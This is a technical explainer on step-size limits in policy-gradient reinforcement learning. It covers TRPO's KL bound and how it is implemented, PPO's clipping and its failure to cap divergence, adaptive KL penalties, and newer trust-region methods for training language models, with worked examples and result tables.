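With $\epsilon=1$, $C$ is 360 at $\gamma=0.9$, $4\times0.99/0.01^2=39{,}600$ at $\gamma=0.99$, and about 4 million at $\gamma=0.999$. Each tenfold increase in the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, therefore makes the penalty roughly a hundred times larger.

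Suppose every state offers the same two actions, one earning 1 point and the other losing 1, and the policy starts by choosing between them at random. The advantages are then +1 and −1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the update that maximises the lower bound raises the better action's probability from 50% to 50.13%, a divergence of 0.0000032 nats. The expected total rises from 0 to 0.25 points, while always choosing the better action would earn 100.

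TRPO's experiments use a budget of 0.01 nats, about 3,100 times larger than that. At 0.01 nats, the penalty in the theorem would be 396 points, but no policy in the example can lose more than 100. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a step of the size TRPO takes.

### Where TRPO departs from the theorem

TRPO caps the KL divergence at $\delta$ instead of subtracting a penalty, because the penalty coefficient $C$ makes the steps too small and a smaller coefficient that worked reliably was hard to choose. A cap is equivalent to a penalty whose coefficient adjusts at every update, like the multiplier $\lambda$ in the formula for the best step. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar problem with fixed penalties on unsafe behaviour. In its experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle and was penalised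 for leaving a safe area. With a coefficient of 1 the robot largely ignored the limit, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

The theorem limits the largest divergence in any state, but TRPO limits the mean over the states that the old policy visits. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) says that computing the maximum is intractable when the state space is very large or continuous. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) instead takes the maximum over the sampled states, which is easy to compute but doesn't cover states missing from the batch. Limiting the mean is more permissive than limiting either maximum. If a state accounts for one visit in 1,000, the divergence there can reach almost 10 nats without the mean exceeding 0.01.

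The theorem also assumes exact advantages and exact averages, but TRPO estimates both from a batch. The simpler of its two sampling schemes, "single path", runs the policy from start to finish and credits each action with the discounted rewards that followed. The other, "vine", returns the simulator to states along those runs, tries several actions from each, and reuses the same random numbers for every branch. Vine's estimates are much less noisy, but it takes more simulation and only works when earlier states can be restored.

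Finally, TRPO computes its proposed step from a linear approximation of the surrogate and the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. This departure does less harm than the others because TRPO then checks the step on the batch using the exact formulas for both.

### What later bounds repaired

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, showed that a mean is enough for a guarantee. With $d_{\text{old}}$ for the old policy's discounted visits, scaled to sum to one, the bound is

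$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\Big[\bar A(s)-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(s)\Big].$$

Here $\bar A(s)$ is the new policy's average advantage over the old one in state $s$, $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is the total variation between the two policies in that state, and $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value of $\bar A(s)$ in any state. The mean of $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ suffices because the new policy can reach unfamiliar states only by first acting differently in familiar ones. The total variation between the two policies' state-visit distributions is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this mean.

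Pinsker's inequality converts this into a statement about TRPO's own constraint. The old policy satisfies the constraint and has an average advantage of zero over itself, so the best permitted policy has a surrogate gain of at least zero. An update with a mean divergence of at most $\delta$ therefore satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

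This limits the damage from a bad update but doesn't guarantee an improvement. The limit is also very loose at the usual settings. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, it allows a loss of $1{,}400\,\epsilon'$, while the performance-difference identity alone limits the loss to $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\epsilon'$. At this $\gamma$, the new limit is tighter only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005 nats.

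$\epsilon'$ also still contains a maximum over states, which *Align and Filter* (2026) describes as challenging to evaluate. Achiam's proposed algorithm avoids this by replacing $\epsilon'$ with $\epsilon$, the largest absolute advantage of any single action. But the penalty then becomes $2\gamma\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5 this is larger than $2\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(s)$, the most $\bar A(s)$ can be. In that case, any change to the policy lowers the bound, so maximising the bound leaves the policy unchanged.

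Achiam also showed that the bound still holds for estimated advantages if the penalty in each state increases by twice the largest error there, multiplied by the total variation. More accurate estimates therefore justify larger steps. Using the bound still requires knowing the size of the errors, and the bound doesn't account for the noise from averaging over a finite batch.

### One TRPO update

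For each update, TRPO computes the policy gradient $g$ from a batch of states, actions and estimated advantages. It then uses conjugate gradients to solve $Fx=g$ for the natural gradient $x$.

This method starts from $x=0$ and improves the estimate one direction at a time. The first direction is $g$. Each later direction is based on the remaining error, $g-Fx$, adjusted so that moving along it doesn't undo the progress made along earlier directions. Each iteration takes one Fisher-vector product. In exact arithmetic, the method needs only as many iterations as $F$ has distinct eigenvalues.

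In the example with a copper and a silver coin, $F$ had diagonal entries of 0.25 and 25, and $g$ was (0.25, 2.5). The first iteration gives (0.010, 0.101), which is nearly right for silver but a hundredth of the correct value for copper. The second iteration gives the exact answer, (1, 0.1). Stopping early tends to leave out movement in directions with low curvature.

For networks with thousands of parameters, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports that ten iterations were enough and that more did not speed up learning. Since one Fisher-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient, ten would take over 90% of the total. TRPO can compute the products on a tenth of the batch, so that all ten together take about as much computation as one gradient. The Fisher matrix only sets the scale of the step in each direction, so a rougher estimate does little harm.

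TRPO then multiplies $x$ by $\sqrt{2\delta/x^\top Fx}$. This scaling uses the curvature along $x$ itself, so the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence equals $\delta$ even if conjugate gradients stopped before reaching the exact solution. Estimating $F$ from a subset of the batch can still introduce an error.

Finally, a backtracking line search computes the mean KL divergence and the surrogate at the proposed parameters, without the approximations. If the divergence exceeds $\delta$ or the surrogate has not improved, the search shortens the step and tries again. The default settings on OpenAI's tutorial page, *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, multiply the step by 0.8 each time, for up to ten attempts. The full step usually passes, and when it doesn't, one reduction is usually enough.

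For the coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the downward step that the quadratic formula allowed had an exact divergence of 0.0167 nats, over the budget of 0.01. Shortening the step to 80% of its length reduces the divergence to 0.0096 nats. In the original experiments, TRPO without the line search occasionally took steps large enough to ruin the policy's performance.

TRPO keeps its radius fixed, unlike the textbook trust-region procedure. Its line search checks the surrogate on the batch that produced the step, but doesn't measure the new policy's actual reward. An update can therefore stay within the KL limit and improve the surrogate, yet still make the policy worse.

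### The original experiments

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015) tested TRPO on three simulated robots that had to swim, hop or walk, all with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The policies had between 364 and 8,206 parameters. Training took 200 updates, each based on 50,000 simulated steps for the swimmer and a million for the other two. Both sampling schemes solved all three tasks, as well as the standard test of balancing a pole on a cart, with results averaged over five runs.

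The comparison most relevant to the step budget was between TRPO and the natural gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient, which moves in the same direction but doesn't rescale each step to a set divergence. The researchers tried a range of coefficients and kept the best. The natural gradient did well on the cart and the swimmer, but it learned no gait that moved the hopper or the walker forward. Resetting the step length at every update therefore made a large difference on the harder tasks. But the natural gradient also lacked the line search that TRPO uses to check its constraint, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the rescaling and how much from the line search.

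The evidence for replacing the maximum KL with the mean is much weaker. The researchers could run the maximum version only on the cart, where the policy had six parameters. That version learned somewhat more slowly than the mean version but reached a similar result. In such a small problem, a policy has few opportunities to change drastically in rare states, so the test is weak evidence about larger networks.

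The researchers also trained policies to play seven Atari games from the screen image. Each game took 500 updates and about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The better of the two TRPO variants beat deep Q-learning, a leading method of the time, on four of the games. It scored 7,732 to deep Q-learning's 1,952 on Q*bert, but 34 to 168 on Breakout. A method that combined tree search with supervised training beat TRPO on all seven. The researchers ran each variant once per game and warned that scores varied substantially between runs, so small differences mean little. They had not designed TRPO for Atari, and took the results as a sign that it could work on many kinds of task.

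### Does the budget keep the surrogate reliable?

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the mean KL divergence between successive policies while using TRPO to train a simulated humanoid with a limit of 0.07 nats. The divergence stayed within the limit, and the results were similar on states that had not been used to compute the update. This is mostly to be expected, because TRPO measures the divergence before accepting a step.

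Keeping an update within the KL limit does not guarantee that the surrogate is accurate there. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compared the surrogate with the true reward around TRPO's policies on the same kind of humanoid task. Early in training, parameters with a better surrogate value generally earned more reward, but the paper cautions that the surrogate might not be an accurate proxy. The true reward varied fairly smoothly with the parameters when it was estimated from many samples, but with the number typically used in training, the estimates were so jagged that it would be hard to tell from them whether a single update had helped. A developer can therefore verify that an update moved the policy by 0.01 nats much more easily than that a change of that size was safe.

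## Does PPO's clipping keep an update inside a KL budget?

Clipping in proximal policy optimisation (PPO) doesn't cap the KL divergence of an update, although well-tuned runs often have small divergences. OpenAI researchers introduced PPO in 2017 as the successor to TRPO, which measures an update's KL divergence before accepting it. The main version of PPO doesn't measure the divergence. It uses clipping to remove the incentive to move a sampled action's probability beyond a fixed range.

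### Why PPO dropped the second-order solve

Each TRPO update needs several Fisher-vector products, which can take a lot of computation, according to *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give two other reasons for replacing TRPO: it is relatively complicated, and it doesn't work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. The value function predicts future reward and helps to estimate the advantages.

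PPO was also meant to get more out of each batch. TRPO takes one step per batch and then collects new samples. PPO splits the batch into minibatches, takes an ordinary gradient step on each, and goes through the whole batch several times. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) uses a typical setup for simulated robots, with 10 passes over 2,048 actions in minibatches of 64. That makes 320 gradient steps on samples from the same old policy, which can move the new policy far from the old one.

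### The clipped objective

Let $r=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ be the probability ratio of a sampled action and $A$ its advantage. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big].$$

The clip function leaves $r$ unchanged inside the interval and otherwise replaces it with the nearest endpoint. With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows what happens to each sample's gradient.

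| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | Zero |
| Negative | Zero | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

Inside the clipping interval, both terms of the minimum equal $rA$, so the sample contributes its usual gradient. Outside it, the gradient vanishes only if the ratio has already moved in the direction that the advantage favours. For example, an action with a positive advantage has zero gradient once it has become 1.3 times as likely, but if its ratio has fallen to 0.5, the gradient still raises its probability.

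Taking the minimum preserves the gradient in that second case. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the clipped term alone, which leaves such actions with no gradient, and training failed on all their simulated robot tasks.

### Clipping does nothing on the first step

When PPO starts on a new batch, the policy is still the one that generated it, so every probability ratio $r$ is 1 and the gradient of $rA$ is $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the ordinary policy gradient. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the first step is therefore identical to a step without clipping. The learning rate and the optimiser alone determine its size, and it can move the ratios arbitrarily far outside the clipping interval.

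In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a learning rate of 8 raised the probability of A from 50% to 98% in one step. Clipping wouldn't have changed that step, which raised the ratio to 1.96 and $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ to 1.3 nats, about 130 times the budget in TRPO's original experiments. Clipping would then set the sample's gradient to zero, so further steps on it would leave the probability at 98%.

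Clipping has no effect if a program takes only one gradient step per batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) notes that a clipped objective and the paper's penalty-based alternative then give the same update.

### How ratios drift further out

When clipping zeroes a sample's gradient, the sample stops affecting the parameters, so it can't bring its own ratio back into the interval. Other samples still change the parameters, so the ratio can keep moving.

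Suppose a policy often faces two situations, and one shared parameter adds the same amount to the log-odds of a certain action in both. The action has a positive advantage in both situations and starts at a probability of 10% in the first and 50% in the second. The probability ratio in the first situation reaches 1.2 when the log-odds have risen by 0.20. The ratio in the second reaches 1.2 only when they have risen by 0.41, and the gradient from the second situation keeps changing the parameter until then. By that point, the action's probability in the first situation is 14.3%, a ratio of 1.43.

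Momentum can also keep moving the policy after clipping has removed the gradient. Suppose Adam has been raising an action's log-odds by 0.04 per step on a steady gradient, and a new batch starts with the action at 50%. The ratio passes 1.2 on the 11th step, and the gradient becomes zero. With Adam's usual settings, momentum then shrinks by a tenth per step, so the remaining updates add up to about nine full steps. The probability ends at 69%, which gives a ratio of 1.38 and a KL divergence of 0.078 nats, almost four times the divergence at a ratio of 1.2.

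Wang, He and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range, a small enough step along that gradient will move the ratio further out. Across a million samples, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

They also measured how far the ratios moved in practice, training each policy on simulated robot tasks with ten random seeds and $\epsilon=0.2$. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping interval after PPO finished updating on a batch. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, and the largest KL divergence in any sampled state grew during training.

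Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, found a similar spread on a four-legged robot. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the best setting they tried, and a learning rate that declined to zero, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. More passes over each batch widened the range. Wang, Zhang and Gao likewise found that ten passes consistently pushed ratios outside the clipping interval on a hopping robot. A single pass kept them inside it but earned less reward.

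### Does clipping imply a KL bound of order ε²?

*The Path Not Taken* states that, in training without a KL penalty, clipping bounds the KL divergence at order $\epsilon^2$ for small steps. The proof assumes that clipping keeps the probability ratios inside the clipping interval, an assumption that the robot experiments contradict.

If every possible token's ratio stayed in the clipping interval, the KL divergence would be bounded. For ratios near 1, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the ratio. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this relationship to design a different limit. Ratios within $\epsilon$ of 1 have a variance of at most $\epsilon^2$, so the KL divergence is at most about $\epsilon^2/2$. For $\epsilon=0.2$, the exact maximum is 0.0204 nats, which occurs when tokens holding half the probability become 20% more likely and the rest become 20%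 less likely.

This limit is per token, so a 500-token response could still have a divergence of about 10 nats. *The Path Not Taken* also includes the response length in its proof's first bound, which is proportional to $\epsilon$, and then argues that small steps tighten this bound to order $\epsilon^2$.

Clipping can also fail to limit the KL divergence because it applies only to the actions in the batch. Suppose a policy gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave that token at 50% and change the others to 49.99% and 0.01%. The sampled token's probability ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is 1.8 nats. Wang, He and colleagues proved that the divergence has no upper limit in such cases. Large vocabularies add further problems because most tokens are rare and never appear in a batch.

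*The Path Not Taken* supports its claim with a training run in which the KL divergence stayed bounded. Its standard recipe takes four gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Clipping can't affect the first of those steps. A learning rate this low could keep the divergence small by itself, so a run with clipping can't show whether the clipping or the learning rate was responsible.

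Two theoretical papers from 2026 don't derive a KL bound from clipping either. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* assumes a KL budget at every gradient step and uses it to show that most ratios stay close to 1. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, a KL penalty keeps the ratios within constant limits, and the guarantee for the clipped algorithm holds because the clipping interval is wide enough that clipping never takes effect.

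Real runs can still have a small average divergence. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid using PPO with tuned settings. The largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit, but the mean KL divergence stayed small compared with the limit of 0.07 nats they set for TRPO. Details outside the clipped objective also affected how the divergence changed during training. It rose throughout in a bare version of PPO, but peaked halfway and then fell in the standard version. The researchers concluded that the trust region depends heavily on how the program optimises the objective.

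### The adaptive KL penalty

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version of PPO that measures the divergence. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[rA-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

and adjusts the coefficient $\beta$ after each batch. If the measured divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, the algorithm halves $\beta$. If it is above 1.5 times the target, the algorithm doubles $\beta$. With a target of 0.01 nats, these thresholds are 0.0067 and 0.015. This penalty refers to the sampling policy, unlike the penalty in RLHF that refers to the base model.

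The slope of the KL divergence is zero where the two policies agree, so this penalty doesn't change the first gradient step on a batch either. From the second step on, unlike clipping, it pulls the policy back towards the sampling policy, and the pull gets stronger with distance.

An update can exceed the target because the new $\beta$ applies only to the next batch. The algorithm keeps an update that overshot, whereas TRPO's line search would have shortened it. The correction can also go too far. In the quadratic approximation, the divergence of the best step is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so doubling $\beta$ would reduce a divergence of 0.016 nats to 0.004, which is below the lower threshold. Schulman and colleagues found that large misses were rare, that $\beta$ adjusted quickly, and that performance was not very sensitive to the choice of 1.5 and 2.

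### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared these limits on seven simulated robot tasks. They ran each setting three times per task, for a million time steps per run, and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged each setting's scores over its 21 runs.

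| Limit on the update | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Having a limit affected the score far more than the choice of limit did. The score without a limit is negative because the policy did much worse than random on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. The best clipping result is 0.08 above the best adaptive penalty result, which is less than the 0.12 drop from changing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3. With three runs per task, these results are only weak evidence that clipping works better than penalties.

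The researchers tuned the limits but kept the other settings the same. A learning rate that works with clipping may be much too high without it, so the score of −0.39 doesn't show that PPO needs clipping at every learning rate.

### How much of PPO's performance comes from clipping?

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether clipping explained PPO's advantage over TRPO. They found nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the 2017 paper barely described or left out. These include rescaling rewards, using special initial weights, and gradually lowering the learning rate on some tasks. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without additions like these, as well as a version of PPO without clipping. Each average below comes from at least 80 trained policies.

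| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions raised the average reward in all six comparisons, by 132 to 557 points. Switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by 47 to 242 points, and neither algorithm was always better. On every task, PPO without clipping beat the clipped version that lacked the additions.

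The paper describes the difference between full PPO and the version without clipping as small, which is fair for Hopper and Humanoid but not for Walker2d. There, removing clipping lowered the reward by 13%, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The comparison may also favour the unclipped version, because the researchers searched for its best combination of additions but gave PPO the standard ones.

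Removing clipping did much less damage than in 2017, partly because they chose learning rates for the policy that were 5 to 7.5 times lower without clipping than with it. A lower learning rate can apparently achieve much of the effect of clipping.

Wang, Zhang and Gao instead attribute PPO's performance to its many value-function steps per batch, which they say make its advantage estimates more accurate. When they gave the plain policy gradient one policy step and at least 50 value-function steps per batch, it matched PPO on three robot tasks and beat it on two, over five random seeds. They don't claim that this carries over to language models, and methods such as GRPO have no value function to train.

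### The case for clipping

Clipping can still be useful. Wang, He and colleagues also tested PPO with $\epsilon=0.6$ and without clipping. Ratios and KL divergences became much larger, and both versions failed on every task. The researchers concluded that clipping is necessary, even though it doesn't keep ratios inside the clipping interval. Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest the narrower conclusion that clipping is necessary when the learning rate was chosen for training with clipping. Wang, Zhang and Gao doubt that clipping is the source of PPO's performance, but they agree that it allows more policy steps on each batch, so training needs fewer samples.

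*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes clipping as more robust and easier to tune than the KL penalty. But Wang, He and colleagues report that the adaptive KL penalty earned higher rewards than clipping on three of six robot tasks. On the humanoid, the most complex task, the penalty scored only 3,612, while clipping scored 6,621.

Developers who want a KL budget as well as clipping can measure the divergence during training. The program in OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* takes up to 80 gradient steps on a batch but stops early if the mean KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold, typically 0.01 or 0.05 nats. The page recommends this because clipping can still leave the new policy too far from the old one. The program checks the divergence after each step, so the last step can exceed the threshold.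 Sun and colleagues removed clipping and stopped when the average distance of the probability ratios from 1 became too large. Their method consistently outperformed PPO on simulated control tasks.

Another remedy is to pull the new policy back toward the old one when it moves too far, which clipping doesn't do. Wang, He and colleagues replaced clipping with a KL penalty that applies only when the divergence in a state exceeds a threshold and the sample's objective has improved. Compared with PPO, this raised the average reward by 25% on Walker2d and 15% on Hopper, but lowered it by 6% on a swimming robot.

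Çağatan and colleagues tried a penalty on language models. For each token, they maximise

$$rA-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2,$$

which is highest at $r=1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and $r=1-\epsilon$ for a negative one. Beyond those points, the gradient pulls the ratio back. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using each batch up to 16 times. With clipping, training became unstable at about 8 uses per batch, and most configurations had collapsed by 16. With the penalty, the reward rose more slowly at first but reached a similar level, and training stayed stable for longer.

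## How are step budgets enforced when training large language models?

PPO's clipping tests only the probability ratio of each sampled token. Qi, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, because it covers only one token in a very large vocabulary.

Suppose one update raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. The ratio of new to old probability is 3, so clipping removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive. Another update lowers a token's probability from 99% to 80%. The ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping does nothing. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ is 0.0009 nats for the first update and 0.18 nats for the second, about 200 times as much.

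The total variation between the old and new policies is half the average of $|r-1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. Testing one token's ratio amounts to estimating the total variation from a single draw. In the first update, the total variation is 0.002, but a single draw gives an estimate of 1 if the 0.1% token comes up and 0.001 otherwise.

Qi and colleagues checked which tokens lost their gradients to clipping while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. Most of these tokens had a probability below 15%, and many occurred where the model was unsure what to write next. Removing the clipping limits for tokens below 10% made training substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit gave no significant speed-up. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later declined as the policy's choices became less varied.

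### A bound for responses of finite length

Language-model training usually doesn't discount rewards, which means the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. TRPO's theorem doesn't cover this case because its penalty grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Qi and colleagues derived a replacement theorem that applies to responses of at most $T$ tokens.

The new policy's expected reward is the old policy's average of $R\prod_t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the ratio of token $t$. The gain is therefore the average of $R\,(\prod_t r_t-1)$, and

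$$\prod_{t}r_t-1=\sum_t(r_t-1)\prod_{j>t}r_j.$$

The surrogate $L'$ replaces every product of later ratios with 1. An error thus requires a change at token $t$ and another change after it. If no context has a total variation above $D$, the average of $|r_t-1|$ is at most $2D$, and the later product differs from 1 by at most $2(T-t)D$ on average. Multiplying these and adding up over all tokens gives

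$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ge L'-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward.

This bound permits only tiny steps. $L'$ can't exceed $2\xi TD$, so the right-hand side is positive only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For a 500-token response, that limit is about 0.002, equivalent to a token's probability rising from 50% to 50.2%.

The paper's second bound replaces the penalty with $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the tokens' total variations. Qi and colleagues recommend this bound for long responses, but it can never guarantee an improvement. The surrogate gain $L'$ is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, so the penalty is always at least twice the gain.

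### A mask based on divergence

Their algorithm, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps the structure of PPO and changes the test. It treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. If the sampled token had probability $p$ under the sampling policy and now has probability $q$, the divergence between the two-outcome distributions is

$$D_{\text{bin}}=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

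DPPO removes the token's gradient if $D_{\text{bin}}$ exceeds a threshold and the ratio has already moved in the direction the advantage favours. Any threshold between 0.0009 and 0.18 nats lets the change from 0.1% to 0.3% continue and stops the change from 99% to 80%. A second variant replaces $D_{\text{bin}}$ with the absolute change in probability, $|p-q|$.

$D_{\text{bin}}$ is never larger than the true divergence but can be much smaller. In the earlier example, where only the unsampled tokens' probabilities changed, $D_{\text{bin}}$ is zero although the KL divergence is 1.8 nats. A version of DPPO that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens would detect that shift. The two versions performed about equally well in training, so the changes that $D_{\text{bin}}$ doesn't detect probably mattered little in those runs.

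To test stability, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close to this. Training with unclipped importance weights, which multiply each token's policy gradient by its probability ratio, eventually collapsed, even though learning rates in this kind of training are only around $10^{-6}$. Capping the weights made training collapse sooner.

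Adding a much weaker mask to the unclipped method was enough to prevent collapse. The mask blocked a gradient only when the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which was true of at most 0.5% of updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. This suggests that most of the danger comes from a few initially likely tokens whose probability training sharply reduces. The threshold of 0.5 is also 250 times larger than the total variation at which the theorem stops guaranteeing anything, so the theorem can't explain why the mask works.

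Larger experiments compared DPPO with GRPO using Clip-Higher, a common variant that raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28, and with a method that caps importance weights. Across five setups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose faster and ended higher, while the other methods often became unstable. DPPO also raised reward faster than GRPO when the reward came from a reward model. Higher reward could partly reflect over-optimisation of that reward model, but one of the models trained this way also won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality.

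### Clipping limits that depend on the probability

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a clipping interval for each token from a KL budget. For a token with probability $p$, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest ratio the token could have while the whole distribution stays within $\delta$ nats of the old one. For a given change in one token's probability, the divergence is smallest when all the other probabilities are multiplied by a common factor. This leaves a single unknown, and a short numerical search finds the two ratios at which the divergence equals $\delta$.

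The table compares the results for their recommended budget of 0.05 nats with ordinary clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$.

| Old probability | New probabilities allowed by clipping | New probabilities allowed by BandPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% | almost 0% to 5.4% |
| 10% | 8% to 12% | 3.1% to 22.0% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 34.6% to 65.4% |
| 99% | 79.2% to 100% | 92.2% to 99.998% |

BandPO gives rare tokens far more room to change and likely tokens less. Its search uses the same divergence as $D_{\text{bin}}$, so with the same threshold and old policy, BandPO and DPPO's KL variant drop exactly the same gradients, although two groups derived the rule from different starting points. BandPO therefore also has DPPO's limitation that the probabilities of other tokens may have changed by more than the calculation assumes.

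Li and colleagues trained four models on mathematics, three times each, and measured average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem on three competition benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with Clip-Higher | BandPO, 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
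| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

BandPO had the best average on every model, 0.8 to 2.4 points above the better of the two baselines. Its advantage depends on the budget: on the 3-billion-parameter model, budgets of 0.03 and 0.10 nats gave 20.4% and 20.3%, slightly below Clip-Higher. The 7-billion-parameter model was less sensitive, and BandPO beat both baselines with all three budgets. The results for 0.05 nats may be somewhat inflated because the researchers compared budgets on the same benchmarks they reported.

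Under BandPO, about the same share of tokens lost their gradients as under ordinary clipping, but the share made up of rare tokens with positive advantages fell to nearly zero. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, settled at about 0.2 instead of 0.02. Widening BandPO's interval for likely tokens to match Clip-Higher lowered average accuracy on all four models, so the tighter limits on likely tokens seem to help as well.

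### Projecting a distribution back inside the limit

DPPO and BandPO can stop pushing a token, but neither pulls it back. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection. If a token distribution is more than $\epsilon$ nats from the sampling policy's, TROLL finds the closest distribution that satisfies the limit, with closeness again measured by KL divergence. The answer is a weighted geometric average of the two policies,

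$$\pi_{\text{proj}}\propto\pi_{\text{old}}^{\,w}\;\pi_\theta^{\,1-w},$$

where a one-dimensional search finds the weight $w$ that makes the divergence equal to $\epsilon$.

For the token whose probability fell from 99% to 80%, the divergence is 0.43 nats with the new policy as the first argument, which is the order TROLL uses. If the limit is 0.05 nats, the projection gives the old policy a weight of about 0.45, which raises the token's probability from 80% to 94.5%.

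TROLL computes the probability ratios in the training objective from the projected distribution. The projection is differentiable, so a token outside the limit still contributes a gradient. However, the network still outputs the unprojected distribution, which generates the next batch of responses, so a second term in the objective penalises the divergence between the network's output and its projection. The projected distribution meets the limit exactly, but the penalty only encourages the network, which is the model developers end up using, to stay close to it.

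Projecting the full vocabulary would take too much memory, since Qwen3 has 151,936 possible tokens. TROLL keeps at most the 64 most likely ones, plus the sampled token. Usually 5 to 10 tokens hold 99.999% of the probability.

Becker and colleagues tested the projection with five training algorithms. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on held-out problems from the training collection and on seven other mathematics benchmarks.

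| Algorithm | Held-out, clipping | Held-out, TROLL | Other benchmarks, clipping | Other benchmarks, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
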